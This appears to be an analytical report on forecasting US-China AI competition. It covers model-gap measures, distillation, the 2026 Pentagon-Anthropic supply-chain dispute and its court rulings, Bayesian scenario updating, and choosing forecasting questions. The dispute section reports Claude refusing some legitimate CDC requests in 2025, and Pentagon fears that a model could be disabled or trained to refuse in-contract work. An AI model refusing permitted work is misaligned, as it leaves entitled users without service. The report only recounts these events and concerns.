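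CAISI and the public rankings compare models that companies have released. Suppose an American company finishes a new model and tests it for four months before releasing it. If a Chinese company finishes an equally good model six months after the American company did, and releases it a month later, the public will see a gap of three months. Chinese companies have begun to restrict access to their best models too, so these comparisons could either understate or overstate the real gap.

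The gap also doesn't show where Chinese progress comes from. Some of it may come from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively using distillation to extract abilities from American models. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on it.

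If distillation explains much of that progress, a short lag is weak evidence that China could take the lead, because its models would improve only after American ones did. DeepSeek's good results on public tests and poor results on private ones would fit this explanation, but training aimed at the public tests could produce the same pattern. A better test would be whether the lag grows when American companies make their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defenses in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could now reach nine months. But the rules on renting chips tightened around the same time, so a longer lag would not show which measure had worked.

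A country with weaker models can still have an advantage in adoption. American models cost up to 17 times as much as comparable Chinese ones on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which summarizes a Center for a New American Security report in Chinese. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as American companies adopting Chinese models, according to The Record.

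The gap between American and Chinese models also looks different depending on whether it is measured by downloads or revenue. JPMorganChase cites estimates that global downloads of Chinese and American models reached parity in 2025. Yet China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Download counts exclude most use of closed American models and include models that people download but never run. Revenue leaves out most free use of Chinese models, and neither indicator measures how much work companies do with the models.

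Armed forces may also be slow to use the best models available. According to Huxiu's summary, Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and planning, but energy use and slow responses have held back wide deployment. The PLA's purchasing notices show that it is interested in such systems, but not how quickly they enter service. If Chinese models trailed American ones by eight months, but the PLA took one year to put a new model into service and the American military took two, the PLA would get the same capability four months earlier.

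### Two commercial frameworks

JPMorganChase's geopolitics center and Recorded Future have each tried to combine such indicators into an overall judgment.

| | Recorded Future, May 2025 | JPMorganChase, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Areas compared | Funding, regulation, talent, diffusion, model performance, computing power | Policy, hardware, models and software, finance, socioeconomics, energy, military and security |
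| Method | Data and analysts' judgment in each area | Qualitative scorecard and lists of developments to watch |
| Area where China clearly leads | None | Energy |
| Overall view | China is unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030 | The American lead is meaningful but fragile |

China's one clear lead, in energy, appears in the later framework partly because Recorded Future had no separate category for it. Qian would give energy little weight in judging who will build the best models soon, because chips are the bottleneck. JPMorganChase also considers who will benefit from AI over many years, and cheap electricity could matter more for that.

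In both frameworks, the spread of AI through the economy matters at least as much as having the best model. Recorded Future could not tell which country was ahead in that spread, although China led in patents in many industries. A patent shows that someone has described an invention, but its holder may never use it.

JPMorganChase says that benchmark gaps often overstate practical differences, and it reproduces CAISI's chart as evidence that Chinese models are closing the gap. CAISI used the same chart to show an eight-month lag, and its private tests suggest that well-known benchmarks can understate the difference. Both claims can be true if most customers need only simple work, but JPMorganChase provides no usage data showing that they do.

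Both organizations gain commercially if companies regard the competition as a serious business risk. JPMorganChase's center advises the bank's clients, while Recorded Future sells intelligence about security threats and urges companies to protect themselves against distillation and theft. That interest is a reason to rely more on their underlying data than on their overall ratings, though it doesn't make their findings wrong.

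Neither overall rating comes from a published formula, so another analyst could use the same data and reach a different rating. JPMorganChase's lists would be more useful with numbers and deadlines. For example, the company asks whether American companies can bring the cost of running their models closer to that of Chinese competitors. A forecaster could score that question if it specified two models, a set of tasks and a date.

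## The Pentagon's dealings with technology companies

American companies build the strongest AI models, but the US military benefits only if those companies sell to it on terms both sides accept. Page and colleagues wrote that CSET's Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario, which combined high US-China tension with a booming AI industry, included "deep divisions" between that industry and the Pentagon. They had no forecasts about such divisions in 2020, but Page tried to measure the relationship a year later. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, went to court over how the military may use the company's models.

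### Letting the experts choose the metrics

The Pentagon has long wanted better access to commercial technology, and in 2015 it opened the Defense Innovation Unit to help the military adopt it faster. In 2018 Google employees protested against their company's work for the Pentagon. By 2021 experts disagreed about how deep the rift between the Pentagon and technology companies was and whether it was closing.

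Page defined the relationship as the flow of information, technology and talent between the Pentagon and technology companies that don't depend on defense contracts, and treated more exchange as a better relationship. From interviews with experts, Page identified two measures of the relationship, contracts and the Pentagon's access to skilled staff, and six factors that might affect it: Chinese military aggression, Chinese technology, the strength of the American technology sector, political polarization, distrust of the military and government, and employee protests. Page chose 19 metrics to cover these measures and factors.

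Seventeen of these stakeholders, as Page calls them, then forecast the metrics. Ten expected the relationship to improve over the next five years, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse. Page compared the ten optimists with the other seven, called pessimists here for short. Foretell's crowd forecast the same metrics, with 382 people making more than 2,700 forecasts by November 4, 2021.

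The 17 can't be everyone who took part, because Foretell's *Issue Campaigns* names 19 participants and mentions three who wanted to stay anonymous. Only ten of the 19, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, took part in both the interviews and the survey.

### Disagreeing about the future and about its meaning

One reason two experts can have opposite expectations for the Pentagon's relationship with technology companies is that they disagree about which events are likely. Page calls this a forecast disagreement. For example, both may believe that employee protests would damage the relationship, but only one thinks a protest is likely next year. A crowd with a good forecasting record can help settle this kind of disagreement.

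Now suppose both experts expect technology companies to grow much richer. One thinks rich companies can afford to develop products for the military, while the other thinks they will no longer need the military's money. Page calls this a factor disagreement. A revenue forecast cannot settle it, because the experts already agree about revenue.

The optimists and pessimists made significantly different forecasts on three of the 19 metrics.

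| Forecast for 2024 | Optimists | Pessimists | Crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Americans with low confidence in the military | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Yearly revenue of five big technology companies | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Yearly Pentagon contracts with those companies | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

The five companies are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. "Low confidence" means answering "some" or "very little" in a Gallup survey. The study's appendix gives the pessimists' contract forecast as $1.3 billion instead of $1.4 billion.

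The crowd sided with the pessimists on all three, but that is weaker support for pessimism than it seems, because a forecast of lower revenue is not clearly a bad sign for the relationship. Four of the 17 experts thought a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship, and five thought it would harm it. All four who expected an improvement were optimists, though a split like that could easily arise by chance in so small a group.

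The contract forecasts correlated most strongly with the experts' overall expectations, at 0.7. But Page had defined a better relationship as more exchange, which includes contracts, so experts who expected more contracts had in effect already forecast a better relationship. The correlation therefore does little to explain why the experts disagreed.

The sample was also very small. With 19 comparisons, the usual 5 percent threshold for significance would produce about one false positive on average even if the two groups did not differ. For most metrics, the stakeholders picked one of five broad bands instead of giving a number, so a group's average could shift noticeably if one or two people chose a different band. The crowd also had an advantage because it could keep updating its forecasts. For example, new data on technology fundraising came out after the stakeholders had answered and probably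 raised the crowd's forecasts.

Fourteen of the 17 stakeholders thought that more Chinese military aggression would bring the Pentagon and the companies closer, and none thought it would drive them apart. This conflicts with CSET's scenario, which combines high tension with deep divisions. Both could be right if an outside threat makes companies more willing to work with the military but makes the military less willing to accept their conditions.

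### What happened by 2024

Every group was too optimistic about confidence in the military. In 2024, 61 percent of Americans told Gallup they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in it. The pessimists and the crowd came closer than the optimists, but they expected almost no change from 2021.

All the revenue forecasts were too high. The five companies reported combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion for the year to June 2024, which the crowd and the pessimists overestimated by about a third and the optimists by about half. The forecasters probably gave too much weight to the companies' rapid growth during the pandemic.

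The contract forecast is harder to check because it relied on the Bloomberg Government data that the platform later lost. An analyst could rebuild the series from federal contract records, but would need to match Bloomberg Government's choices about which subsidiaries to include.

### The 2025 agreements

The five companies in Page's metric were an obvious choice in 2021, but most of the companies the Pentagon later turned to for advanced AI were not among them. In July 2025, its AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Of the four, only Google belongs to a company on Page's list.

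The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the Pentagon's notice for OpenAI's agreement listed only about $2 million committed at signing, or 1 percent of its ceiling. OpenAI's agreement was an "other transaction" agreement, a type that USAspending.gov does not include.

Much of the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's model, Claude, would not have appeared under the company's name in contract data. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. If the Pentagon pays a partner for a platform that includes Claude, the data list the partner.

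The relationship was going well by these measures. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support top secret projects. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not yet described those limits as a security risk.

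### A dispute over two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

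Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24 and gave them three days to accept. He said that if they refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its models without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally labeled it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally gives only to companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

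The two sides disagree about what the limits meant. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in a memo justifying the label that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also accused the company of demanding a role in approving operations. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, which the Pentagon saw as a veto over military decisions.

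Anthropic says it never sought one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael has since described the dispute more broadly. In a November interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Only two limits appear in the court record of Anthropic's final position. Michael may have been describing older or commercial terms, or interpreting the limit on autonomous warfare more broadly than Anthropic does.

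OpenAI's terms make it harder to say what the Pentagon objected to. OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound like Anthropic's. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's contracts tie them to existing law, so that they fit an "any lawful use" clause. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater." If he was right, the two companies' terms could differ greatly in what they let the military do, even though they are described in similar ways.

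### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon used two laws to label Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2-1, September 25, 2026 |
| Main reason | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models | Anthropic might restrict its models in ways that harm military work |

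In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin noted that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was hostile. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

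The majority of the appeals court in Washington held that the other law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train a future version to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. They said they had "no quarrel" with the ruling in San Francisco.

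That fear has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that it was deliberate. The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

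On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. In three major cases since 2018, the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

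For now the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. It does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude. The Pentagon was reportedly on course to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Rising contracts and worsening conflict

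The Pentagon's AI contracts were growing rapidly while this dispute developed. Brookings found that obligations under federal AI contracts, most of them the Pentagon's, had grown at least fourfold over a period ending in March 2026, the month the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An analyst who measured the relationship by contract value would have missed the dispute and concluded that relations were better than ever.

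A dispute with a company can increase the Pentagon's contract spending. Suppose the Pentagon pays one company $100 million a year for AI, then ends the contract over the terms of use. It pays a rival $100 million for the same service and another $20 million to move its data and retrain staff. Contract value rises by 20 percent because the relationship with the first company broke down. Under Page's definition, this could count as an improvement, since more money and technology would be changing hands.

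Contract value also leaves out most of the harm to the supplier. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, which is little for a company that went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. But the company told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Much of this risk came from pressure on other companies to stop working with Anthropic.

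Some cooperation can continue after a public break. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after its talks with the company had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. An analyst who relied on the two sides' public statements would have missed this continued use.

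None of Page's 19 metrics covered the terms on which companies sell to the military. The closest was the chance that employees at one of the five big companies would protest its work for the Pentagon, which the crowd put at 25 percent for the following year. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the brief would not have counted toward that metric because it backed another company's lawsuit.

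Forecasters could score more direct questions about terms, such as whether the Pentagon will exclude an American AI supplier over its usage policy by a given date, or how many of its main suppliers will publicly accept an "any lawful use" clause. These questions should cover several companies, because one bitter dispute may not be typical of the industry. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns Anthropic had.

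## Using the data to revise the probability of each scenario

A trade figure or a contract total becomes evidence about the future once an analyst says how probable it would be in each scenario. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, then gives the revised probabilities. In words, the new odds between two scenarios equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

P(A | data) ÷ P(B | data) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × [P(data | A) ÷ P(data | B)]

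P(A) is the probability of scenario A before the data arrive, and P(A | data) is its probability afterwards. P(data | A) is the probability of seeing these data if A is happening. Suppose A and B are the only possible scenarios and start out equally likely. If the data are three times as probable under A as under B, the new odds are 3 to 1 in favor of A, and A's probability rises from 50 to 75 percent.

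### What ticks and crosses leave out

For each predictor, Page and colleagues listed the trend departure and gave each scenario a tick or a cross. These marks show whether the evidence supports a scenario, but not how strongly. The trend departure doesn't show this either, because it measures how surprising a number is given its past values, and a surprising number is evidence for a scenario only if that scenario made it more probable.

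Virtually Integrated got a tick and Domestic & Securitized a cross for remote software jobs, the biggest surprise in the 2020 table. But the pandemic would have caused a jump in remote work on the way to either scenario. If the jump had a 90 percent chance under Virtually Integrated and an 80 percent chance under Domestic & Securitized (invented figures), the likelihood ratio was only about 1.1. An indicator that stays on trend can be stronger evidence than that if one of the scenarios implied a sharp change.

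The 2020 table also lists remote work and skilled migration as "not a predictor" of Tense Economic-Security Balance, but Bayes' rule requires a probability for that entry too. An analyst can't tell whether a rise in remote work favors Virtually Integrated over the Tense scenario without estimating how likely that rise would be under each.

### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented. The three scenarios start at one third each, and the analyst then learns that trade has hit a record, that AI investment is booming and that Pentagon AI spending is rising.

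| | Tense | Virtually Integrated | Domestic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of record trade in this scenario | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Probability after record trade** | **30%** | **60%** | **10%** |
| Chance of an AI investment boom | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Probability after the boom** | **33%** | **66%** | **1%** |
| Chance of rising Pentagon AI spending | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
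| **Probability after rising spending** | **73%** | **24%** | **3%** |

Each probability in the final row is the product of the three chances in its column (0.144, 0.048 or 0.006) divided by the sum of those products, 0.198. The starting probabilities cancel because they are equal. The order of the evidence affects the intermediate probabilities but not the final ones.

Record trade makes Virtually Integrated the most likely scenario. The investment boom nearly rules out the Domestic scenario, but the other two both include a boom, so the odds between them stay at 2 to 1 for Virtually Integrated. Pentagon spending then shifts those odds by a factor of six toward the Tense scenario, making it three times as likely as Virtually Integrated.

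### Noisy readings

That factor of six assumes that the spending figure is right. Pentagon contract data arrive late and change after publication, so suppose that half of all readings are no better than coin flips, which show a rise half the time whatever the truth. The chance of a reported rise is then

Tense: (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.55

Virtually Integrated: (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30

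The noise lowers the likelihood ratio from 6 to about 1.8. The final probabilities become 47 percent for Tense, 51 percent for Virtually Integrated and 2 percent for Domestic, which puts Virtually Integrated ahead instead of Tense. Virtually Integrated led Tense by 2 to 1 before the spending data came in, so those data could put Tense ahead only if the ratio were above 2.

Few single readings justify a ratio as high as six. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a series of talks on forecasting, Tetlock (2015) said that good forecasters change their estimates in small steps, because most news is minor, and move quickly only when something big happens.

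### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the chances also assumes that, within each scenario, knowing one indicator doesn't help predict another. Suppose the analyst adds rising AI budget requests as a fourth indicator, with the same probabilities as rising spending. The probability of the Tense scenario then increases from 73 to 91 percent. But requests and contracts often concern the same programs, so if one has risen, the other probably has too.

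The remedy is to ask how probable the new reading is given both the scenario and the earlier readings. If spending has already risen, a rise in requests might have a 90 percent chance in the Tense and Domestic scenarios and a 70 percent chance in Virtually Integrated. The ratio of these chances is then 1.3 instead of 6, and the probability of the Tense scenario rises only to 77 percent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about combining human and machine judgments, where the value of the two signals together is what matters.

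The Good Judgment Project allowed for this when it combined forecasts. It moved the crowd's average closer to 0 or 100 percent, reasoning that when people with different information lean the same way, together they justify more confidence than any one of them has. According to Tetlock, the project typically did not adjust its best forecasters' averages this way, because they already knew each other's arguments. CSET's four measures of tension similarly overlapped in part. The pandemic reduced both trade and visas, so a fall in both in 2020 was weaker evidence of hostility than two independent signs would have been.

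### Leaving room for a fourth scenario

CSET left out the combination of low tension and a declining AI industry, which in effect gives it a prior probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise that probability.

If trade had hit a record but neither AI investment nor Pentagon AI spending had taken off, the same invented figures, with only three scenarios, would put Virtually Integrated at 64 percent, even though an AI boom is one of its two defining features. Suppose instead that the fourth scenario is included with a starting probability of 10 percent and the others start at 30 percent each. If record trade has a 50 percent chance under the fourth scenario and each of the other two observations has a 90 percent chance, the fourth scenario rises to 45 percent, the highest of the four, and Virtually Integrated falls to 36 percent.

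The evidence in the main example would lower the probability of the fourth scenario from 10 percent to below 1 percent, so including that scenario does little harm if it is wrong. An analyst should also reserve some probability for futures that fit none of the four scenarios.

### How the three scenarios turned out

The Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario fits 2025 best. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent, both countries' defense budgets had grown, and private investors were putting large sums into AI. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March. The American government also weighed business against security, as the scenario describes, when it agreed in August to let Nvidia sell a weaker AI chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

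| Scenario | What matched 2025 | What did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | High tension, an AI boom, rising defense budgets, disputes over chip exports and foreign engineers | Fighting in the South China Sea, a boom that began with the pandemic, deep divisions between the Pentagon and AI companies |
| Virtually Integrated | An AI boom | Falling tension, falling Pentagon investment in AI, global remote workforces |
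| Domestic & Securitized | High tension, a sharp fall in trade, more secrecy about leading AI models | A lasting slump, a nearly complete economic break, no money for start-ups |

Several details of the winning scenario did not come true. Chinese and Philippine vessels collided in the South China Sea, but American and Chinese forces did not fight there. Aiken and Page expected the boom to come from health screening, driverless cars and factory robots that the public had grown used to during the pandemic. The boom came mainly from chatbots and other systems that generate text and images, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They also expected the trade-off between security and privacy to become deeply partisan and reshape party politics, but it had not clearly done so.

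The deep divisions between the Pentagon and industry were not visible in 2025 either. Four leading AI developers signed agreements with the Pentagon that summer, and the Pentagon did not publicly break with Anthropic until 2026. An analyst checking the scenarios at the end of 2025 would have marked this detail wrong, but might have marked it partly right a few months later.

Detailed scenarios nearly always get something wrong, because each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has five independent details, each with a 70 percent chance of coming true, there is only a 17 percent chance that all five will. An analyst therefore has to decide what counts as the scenario happening before assigning it a probability. The Tense scenario, for example, happened if it requires only high tension and an AI boom, but not if every sentence in it must be true.

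How tense relations appear also depends on the month. Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in the autumn, and Trump has since sought warmer relations, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026). Aiken and Page list a truce as one of their metrics, but it is ambiguous evidence because two governments on good terms would not need one.

### Public opinion of China

CSET treated a rise in Americans' unfavorable views of China as a sign of tension, using surveys by the Pew Research Center. Pew moved its American surveys from telephone to an online panel in 2020, according to *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) includes both the telephone and online series.

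| Survey | Unfavorable, by telephone | Unfavorable, online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2018 | 48% | |
| March 2020 | 66% | 79% |
| Summer 2020 | 73% | |
| Spring 2021 | | 77% |
| Spring 2022 | | 82% |
| Spring 2023 | | 83% |
| Spring 2024 | | 81% |
| Spring 2025 | | 77% |
| Spring 2026 | | 71% |

In March 2020 the online figure for unfavorable views was 13 points higher than the telephone figure. An analyst who joined the telephone series to the online series would find that unfavorable views rose 11 points between March 2020 and spring 2021, but the online series alone shows a fall of two points.

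Foretell's forecasters had to cope with this change in survey method. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. residents will have an unfavorable view of China* (2020) gave them the telephone figures as background and asked them to forecast the figure for 2022. Their final forecast averaged about 72 percent, and they gave the correct answer, above 80 percent, only a 14 percent chance. The forecast was about ten points too low, a smaller error than the gap between the two survey methods. However, the question stayed open until August 2021, so forecasters may have had time to notice the change.

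Taken alone, the online series was useful evidence. Unfavorable views stayed near 80 percent through 2024, although Virtually Integrated implied that they should have fallen. An analyst could have missed this because the series did not depart dramatically from its trend.

In 2025, American opinion of China improved slightly even as trade relations worsened. In a survey conducted as the tariff conflict was escalating, unfavorable views fell four points, the first significant yearly decline since 2017, according to Radio Free Asia's *Americans dislike China slightly less, survey finds* (2025). Over the following year, favorable views rose eight points among Democrats and two among Republicans. Some Democrats may have been reacting more to Trump's policies than to China's actions, in which case the indicator was partly measuring American party politics.

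CSET would also have recorded either more tension or less, depending on which survey question it used. Between spring 2021 and spring 2022, the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China rose by five points, while the share calling China an enemy fell from 34 to 25 percent.

A small crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median forecast of 22.1 percent for the share of Americans who would view China favorably in 2025, close to the actual result of 21 percent (Metaculus, *What percent of Americans will hold a favorable view of China*, 2025). But even an accurate forecast of an indicator doesn't help an analyst choose between scenarios that imply similar values for it.

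### Visas, technology revenue and jobs

According to CSET, the crowd in 2020 expected Chinese citizens to receive 5.5 percent of O visas if Joe Biden won the presidential election and 3.5 percent if Donald Trump did. It also expected 68 percent of Americans to view China unfavorably in 2022 under Biden and 74 percent under Trump. These paired forecasts are closer than ticks and crosses to what Bayes' rule requires, because they give an indicator's expected value under each election result. Only the forecasts for the actual winner can be scored.

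One weakness of visas as a measure of US-China tension is that a president's general immigration policy also affects them. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. The fee applied to workers from every country, so it is little evidence about relations with China. It fits the Tense scenario better as an example of the government and technology companies fighting over foreign talent, a predictor for which Aiken and Page had no indicator.

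Technology revenue was an early sign that the Domestic scenario was failing. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, and Microsoft* (2020), which opened that September, described a deepening economic crisis. By July 2021, according to Vanian's *Apple, Google, and Microsoft just posted astonishing numbers* (2021), those three companies had reported combined sales of nearly $190 billion and profit of $57 billion for a single quarter.

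However, this evidence was weaker than it looked, because good results at the largest companies were also possible in the Domestic scenario, where large technology companies survive the slump and dominate the industry. Fundraising by start-ups was a better test, because it would dry up in that scenario.

Job postings are harder to interpret. CSET counted advertisements for machine-learning skills as a sign of commercial investment in AI, and in 2020 the crowd expected the number to stay on trend. A company can spend billions on chips and data centers without hiring many engineers, so postings could easily understate a boom like the one in 2025 by a lot.

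Remote work surged, as the crowd forecast, but it did not lead to the global workforces described in the Virtually Integrated scenario. By January 2025, Amazon had ordered its office staff back five days a week. The largest departure in CSET's table was therefore a poor guide to 2025.

### What would have shown it early

An analyst following CSET's 2020 list could have ruled out most of the Virtually Integrated scenario by the end of 2022. Opinion of China had not recovered, and the United States had just cut China off from advanced chips. The list had no question about controls on a whole technology, but it had six about trade bans on particular companies, which measured the same kind of hostility. Total trade would have misled the analyst, because it reached a record that year.

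Choosing between the two tense scenarios would have taken longer. Technology shares and start-up funding fell in 2022, which fit Domestic & Securitized better. The AI investment boom became clear only in 2023. Pentagon AI spending could not have helped, since it would rise in both scenarios.

This account has the benefit of hindsight. Someone who knows how 2025 turned out can easily assign a high likelihood ratio to chip controls and a low one to record trade. A fair test requires analysts to write down the probabilities before the data arrive, which CSET did not do.

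### Choosing questions by what the answer would change

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) develop Tetlock's idea of question clusters in *A Better Crystal Ball*. They take four RAND scenarios for China in 2050 and propose questions that would give early signs of "Triumphant China", the one in which China is most successful. The questions include whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwan-held island, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, and when its state broadcaster would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. Each question should help distinguish the scenarios, and the set should be varied enough that no single development dominates it.

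China did not take the island, and its economy grew by about 5 percent in 2023. Forecasters can learn little about 2050 from either answer. Growth above 10 percent would have been striking, but it was unlikely in any scenario, so forecasters could have expected to learn little from the growth question.

A measure called value of information takes this into account. It is the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty on average, counting both possible answers and how likely each is:

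value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p if yes) + (1 − q) × H(p if no)]

Here p is the current probability of the scenario and q is the chance that the answer is yes. H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when the outcome is certain to 1 when it is a 50-50 bet:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose an analyst considers the Tense and Virtually Integrated scenarios equally likely and can ask one question about next year. The figures are again invented.

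| | Will the two navies exchange fire? | Will the US tighten chip controls? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of yes if Tense | 2% | 60% |
| Chance of yes if Virtually Integrated | 0.1% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 20 | 3 |
| Probability of Tense after a yes | 95% | 75% |
| Probability of Tense after a no | 49.5% | 33% |
| Value of information | 0.008 bits | 0.125 bits |

A naval clash would show almost conclusively which scenario is occurring, but there almost certainly won't be one, and its absence would change the probabilities very little. The question about chip controls is about 16 times as informative, on average, as the question about a clash.

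The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, has used this measure to choose questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). They asked each person for events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would greatly change that person's estimate of the risk. The answers form a tree because an event's probability may depend on what happened earlier. In a tree for US-China relations, the first question might be whether the United States will tighten chip controls. If it does, the next might be whether China will cut off rare-earth exports.

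The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and how their view of the extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Nine of the 13 interview questions in the full comparison were more informative than any of the ten popular ones.

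Popular questions were a weak comparison, since nobody had chosen them for this purpose. Even the best interview question had only about 6 percent of the maximum possible value. The result also rests on eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions start to settle in 2030. Superforecasters also seemed to give more weight to questions about concrete harms, while experts gave more to questions about AI capabilities and whether developers had made AI safe.

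McCaslin and colleagues considered labor the method's main drawback and suggested using language models to reduce it. These models can now write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) produced 1,499 questions this way. Their instructions for breaking a question into subquestions call for ones that differ from one another, which also limits double counting.

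Choosing informative questions is harder than writing clear ones. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket. For each one, the models had to propose a smaller question whose answer would move the odds, and the test measured how far the odds moved around the time that answer became known. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment chosen at random and 0.129 for the largest movement in the period. Only three of the models clearly beat random timing. Stronger models released since then probably do better, because scores rose with general ability.

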